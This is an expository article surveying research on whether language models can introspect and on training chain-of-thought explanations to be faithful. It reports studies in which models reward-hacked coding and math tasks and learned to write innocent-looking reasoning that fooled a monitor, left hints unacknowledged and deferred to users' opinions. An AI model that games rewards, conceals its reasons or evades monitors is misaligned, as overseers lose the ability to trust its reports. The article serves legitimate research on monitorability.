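An accurate self-report does not show that a model has privileged access to its own computation. Suppose a model correctly reports that a professor's opinion probably swayed its answer. It may have detected the influence, or it may have learned from its training data that language models tend to defer to experts. In the second case, any other model with the same training data could have given the same report about the first model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of adding by carrying the 1 seems to come from such general knowledge, and it was wrong about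 the model's own method.

Researchers therefore compare the model with an outsider:

advantage = (model's accuracy about itself) − (outsider's accuracy about the model)

If a model correctly predicts 80% of its own choices, and a second model trained on records of those choices also predicts 80% of them, the first model has no advantage in predicting itself.

The comparison is fair only if the outsider has the same evidence and as much computing power. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a self-report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any report a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less. The paper describes an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else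 who saw the thermometer.

### Guessing the sampling temperature

Song and colleagues were responding to Comşa and Shanahan, who had described a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly judged its own sampling temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the software draws tokens. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before applying the softmax. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2.

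Song and colleagues asked two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence and others for a crazy one. All four models almost always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting.

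The researchers then showed each sentence to all four models and asked about the temperature of the model that wrote it. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

The models' reports relied on general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like. But temperature is hard for a model to detect, because the software applies it after the forward pass and no hidden state contains it. The only trace is whether the sampled tokens were ones the model had given a low probability, and a single sentence provides little evidence of that. A model that fails this test may still be able to report what its hidden states do contain.

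### Predicting its own choices

Other results are more favorable, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. It describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. By contrast, models' stated judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

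Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could succeed at Binder and colleagues' task by computing the answer it would give and then describing that answer. This would still be privileged access, because a different model cannot run the same computation, but it would not require the model to monitor anything. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had a small advantage over borrowed ones, but this is weaker evidence because no outsider had studied the model.

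Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things such as condos on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five features, so the models could not infer them from common sense, and the training examples showed only choices. When the two models were asked how much each feature mattered, their answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on accurate reports raised the trained models' correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for people whose weights had not been part of that further training.

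So the models could report something they had never seen in words. But training may have stored a fact about each preference alongside the preference itself, and the models may have recalled that fact when they answered. An outsider could also have estimated the preference weights from enough examples of the models' choices, as Plunkett's team did.

### Models trained to describe their own internals

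*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which Li and colleagues first posted in November 2025, goes beyond choices to the hidden states themselves. The researchers set three tasks:

- **Feature description.** Given a direction in the target model's hidden states, the explainer says what kind of text activates it. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
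- **Activation patching.** The explainer predicts whether and how the output changes when researchers replace part of a hidden state, such as one for Paris with one for Rome.
- **Hint removal.** The explainer predicts whether and how the target's answer to an exam question changes when the researchers remove a line such as "Hint: A".

Li and colleagues used existing interpretability methods to get the correct answers, then trained a copy of the target model to give those answers. They trained other models on the same data for comparison. The table gives scores out of 100.

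| Task | Target | Trained copy of the target | Other trained model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Activation patching, exact match | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| Hint removal, exact match | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

The copy beat the other model on every task, and it reached 71–89% of its final scores when trained on only 0.8% of the feature descriptions. The untrained copies did badly, so without training these models hardly use whatever access they have to their own computation.

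Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage follows from the architecture. A model already works with its own hidden states, while a different model first has to learn to translate them. Li and colleagues' results on feature description support this. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored 63.9 when it had to learn the translation during training and 74.1 when the researchers fitted a translation beforehand. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, scored 77.0, about the same as the copy. An explainer therefore needs to be similar to the target, but it can be a different model.

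The reply fits hint removal less well, because there the explainer receives only text and has no hidden states to translate. The copy of Qwen3-8B probably does better because it can work out what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint, much as in Binder and colleagues' experiment. Llama, by contrast, has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets earlier experiments similarly, concluding that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because of their own learned abstractions, but that this does not show they are explicitly aware of their processing.

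The advantage also disappears on harder questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict which edits to a prompt would change an odd behavior, such as the mistake about the random-number code. They trained each model on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The two studies may disagree because a model can recompute a one-letter answer in a single pass, but probably not all of a long response.

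### Whether the source of the accuracy matters

For many uses, a correct description of a feature is just as helpful if its accuracy comes from shared representations, and a method that needs so little training data saves a lot of work. An auditor who suspects a model may not have to rely on its description of itself if a closely related model can describe it equally well.

Where a report comes from matters more when nobody can check it. Researchers could score these explainers only because they could run the experiments whose results the explainers predicted. A model that succeeds by recomputing its answer reports what it would do now, which may differ from what it did earlier if sampling had picked an unlikely token. The explainers are specially trained copies that describe a frozen original, so training them does not improve the original's own answers when a user asks it why. On activation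 patching, the exact-match score was 64%, so more than a third of the predictions were wrong in some respect.

Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard for introspection, which requires a second-order state that represents another of the model's states as such. They argue that accurate reports are not enough, because a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state was unusually large could be reliable without monitoring anything in their sense.

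Singh and colleagues tested a related claim about Claude. In an earlier experiment, researchers had told Claude that they might inject thoughts, added a vector for a concept to its hidden states, and found that it could sometimes detect the injection. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the original result, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even with a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, they could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

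An auditor could still use an alarm that responds to unusual hidden states, whether or not second-order states produce it. The more practical problem is that the alarm also goes off for other reasons, as the obsession prompts showed.

### Changing how the model solves the problem

Early attempts to make explanations more faithful changed the procedure so that the answer had to depend on the written explanation. They did not train the model to observe itself.

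In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model split a question into parts and answer each part in a new prompt that left out the original question. To decide whether Napoleon could have seen the Eiffel Tower, the model might ask when Napoleon died and when the tower was built. A final prompt then combines the answers, 1821 and 1889. The method used only prompting, with no training. The final answers depended on the written steps much more than with an ordinary chain of thought, though the method lost some of the accuracy that a chain of thought provides.

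When sub-questions are answered separately, a hint in the original question can affect an answer only if the sub-question repeats it. But the hint is in the model's context when it generates the sub-questions, so the model can leave out one that would count against the hinted answer.

Lyu and colleagues' *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also from 2023, had OpenAI's Codex translate each problem into code, which an ordinary program then ran. The method again used only prompting, and it beat standard chain of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks. For the Huhulians' TVs, the code might be 0.30 × 0.24, from which the program would return 0.072, or 7.2%. Because the program calculates the answer from the code, the code must accurately describe that calculation.

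The guarantee does not cover the translation. If a hint pointed to 15.6%, the model could write 0.30 × 0.52 instead. The code would show how 15.6% was calculated, but not that the model chose 0.52 because of the hint. The guarantee also depends on a real program doing the calculation. In FLARE, a later method, the model writes a logic program and then simulates running it, so the answer could again come from something other than the program.

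### Rewarding correct answers

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning it writes. It might still make explanations more faithful, because when a model needs its chain of thought to solve hard problems, training favors putting useful information there.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by training a Claude model on difficult math and coding problems. The rate at which it acknowledged hints at first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, relative to where it started. The rate then leveled off at 28% and 20%, despite further training. The reward did not favor mentioning hints, and a model can solve math problems without learning to mention them.

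*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found that this kind of training makes reasoning easier to monitor. It suggests that the improvement comes largely from the models' reasoning becoming narrower and more predictable. Training on very hard problems brought almost no improvement, which fits poorly with the idea that models reason more openly when they need the chain of thought more.

### Rewarding explanations that predict other answers

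*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Hase and Potts, rewards the explanation directly. In its main version, the training works as follows:

1. The model answers a two-option question that contains a hint, and answers it again without the hint.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought from the hinted question and predicts the answer to the other one.
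3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its chain of thought to state the hint's influence, until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
4. Training makes the successful chains more probable and the misleading ones less probable.

Hase and Potts score the result with the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of two shares, the share of real influences that the simulator detects and the share of harmless hints that it correctly judges harmless. Training raised the score for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one of them, the simulator detected 12% of real influences before training and 87% afterward, with false alarms below 3%. Training also improved the score for Qwen3-235B, by far more than any instruction to explain itself faithfully did.

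One question asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally say yes, but would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion. The model does answer yes without the user's opinion, so its explanation after training is correct about what would have changed the answer.

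The account may still misdescribe the process. The reward depends only on whether the simulator predicts correctly, and nobody tested whether the model had first settled on yes and then deferred. Because the chain of thought comes before the answer, training could also have changed how the model decides, so that it now follows the procedure it writes down.

The gains carried over to hints absent from training, on which gpt-oss-120b scored 81%. But Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on hints that argued for an answer and only from 53% to 57% on hints that argued against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. When Hase and Potts used varied related questions in place of hints, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the datasets, it rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict, and its explanations had not become more useful.

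### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues use a reward that requires no hints and no second model. It is higher when a chain of thought makes the model's own output more predictable. For a prompt x, the model writes 16 chains, z₁ to z₁₆, each followed by an output. Before some scaling, the reward for chain i and its output oᵢ is

log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [ (1/16) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ].

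If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and an average of 0.2 across all 16 chains, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If its probability is 0.8 after every chain, the reward is zero, because the particular chain made no difference.

The team trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on tasks that allowed cheating. In one, code could pass by containing the expected results of two visible tests. In another, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a math problem. They also rewarded chains of thought that a monitor judged honest, which taught the models to write innocent-looking reasoning while they cheated. Adding the new reward kept the monitor much more accurate. It ended cheating on the coding task and prevented it on the math task, but only reduced it on a third task, translating theorems into a proof checker's language.

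A judge also rated how completely each chain covered the reasoning behind the output, on a scale from 0 to 4. Compared with the monitor reward alone, the new reward raised this score from 1.67 to 2.60 in coding and from 0.97 to 2.47 in the theorem task, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 in math. The math models trained with the monitor reward alone scored 3.27 even though they had learned to fool the monitor, so a high coverage score is poor evidence of honest reasoning.

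A model can also make its output predictable by stating it early. Anwar and colleagues tried to provoke this by telling gpt-oss-120b that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. After training, 55% of its reasoning chains contained the answer at least twice, compared with about 4% under an ordinary prompt. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of the chains, and the measured information rose little, from 0.051 to 0.064. Still, the repetition suggests that the reward can favor text that adds nothing to the explanation.

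A more basic problem is that reasoning can be informative without being true. If a professor's opinion leads a model to invent a counting error that gives 1,562, the error predicts the answer (d) very well, so the reasoning would earn a high reward even though it never mentions the professor.

### Mentioning a factor without reporting it more accurately

Training can raise acknowledgment rates without making reports more accurate, because those rates leave out cases in which the hint had no effect. Suppose a hint changes a model's answer to 50 questions and makes no difference to 50 others. After training, the model names the hint as a reason more often in both groups:

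| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hint named, of the 50 answers it changed | 20 | 40 |
| Hint named, of the 50 answers it did not change | 10 | 30 |
| Acknowledgment rate | 40% | 80% |
| Explanations that are right about the hint, of 100 | 60 | 60 |

The acknowledgment rate doubled after training, but the model is right about whether the hint changed its answer exactly as often as before. An explanation that names the hint is now less reliable, because the hint had changed the answer in 20 of 30 such cases before training (67%) and in 40 of 70 afterward (57%).

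Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give the model a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions a factor that changed its answer or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take credit, the explanation should mention that word.

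The researchers measure success by the correlation between influence and mention, which would be 0.22 in both columns of the table above. For inserted words, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also trained the models on added opinions, such as a teacher's view of the answer. The paper reports the same scores for two different training methods in that experiment, so at least one pair may be a mistake.

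The other method trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. They learned to detect this influence fairly well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55, but did not reliably disclose it in their explanations, which often still claimed that the word had made no difference.

Even a reward that counts both groups does not require a model to observe its own computation. The model could learn which kinds of words and opinions usually change its answers, and mention only those. Such a rule would fail on an unfamiliar kind of influence, and the results look more like that failure than like a general ability to observe computation. Llama-3.1-8B, trained only on inserted words, reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions. Training on opinions did not carry over to inserted words, and Qwen3-8B showed no similar transfer.

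A model can also make a report accurate by changing its behavior. *Self-CTRL* rewards agreement between a model's descriptions of itself and its behavior elsewhere. If a model describes itself as refusing requests involving cultural discrimination but answers some of them, it can increase its reward by correcting the description or by refusing those requests. A developer might prefer that it refuse, but this change would not show an auditor why the model had answered the requests before. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their method. They labeled the factors that mattered before training and did not update these labels, so part of the measured improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to match them.
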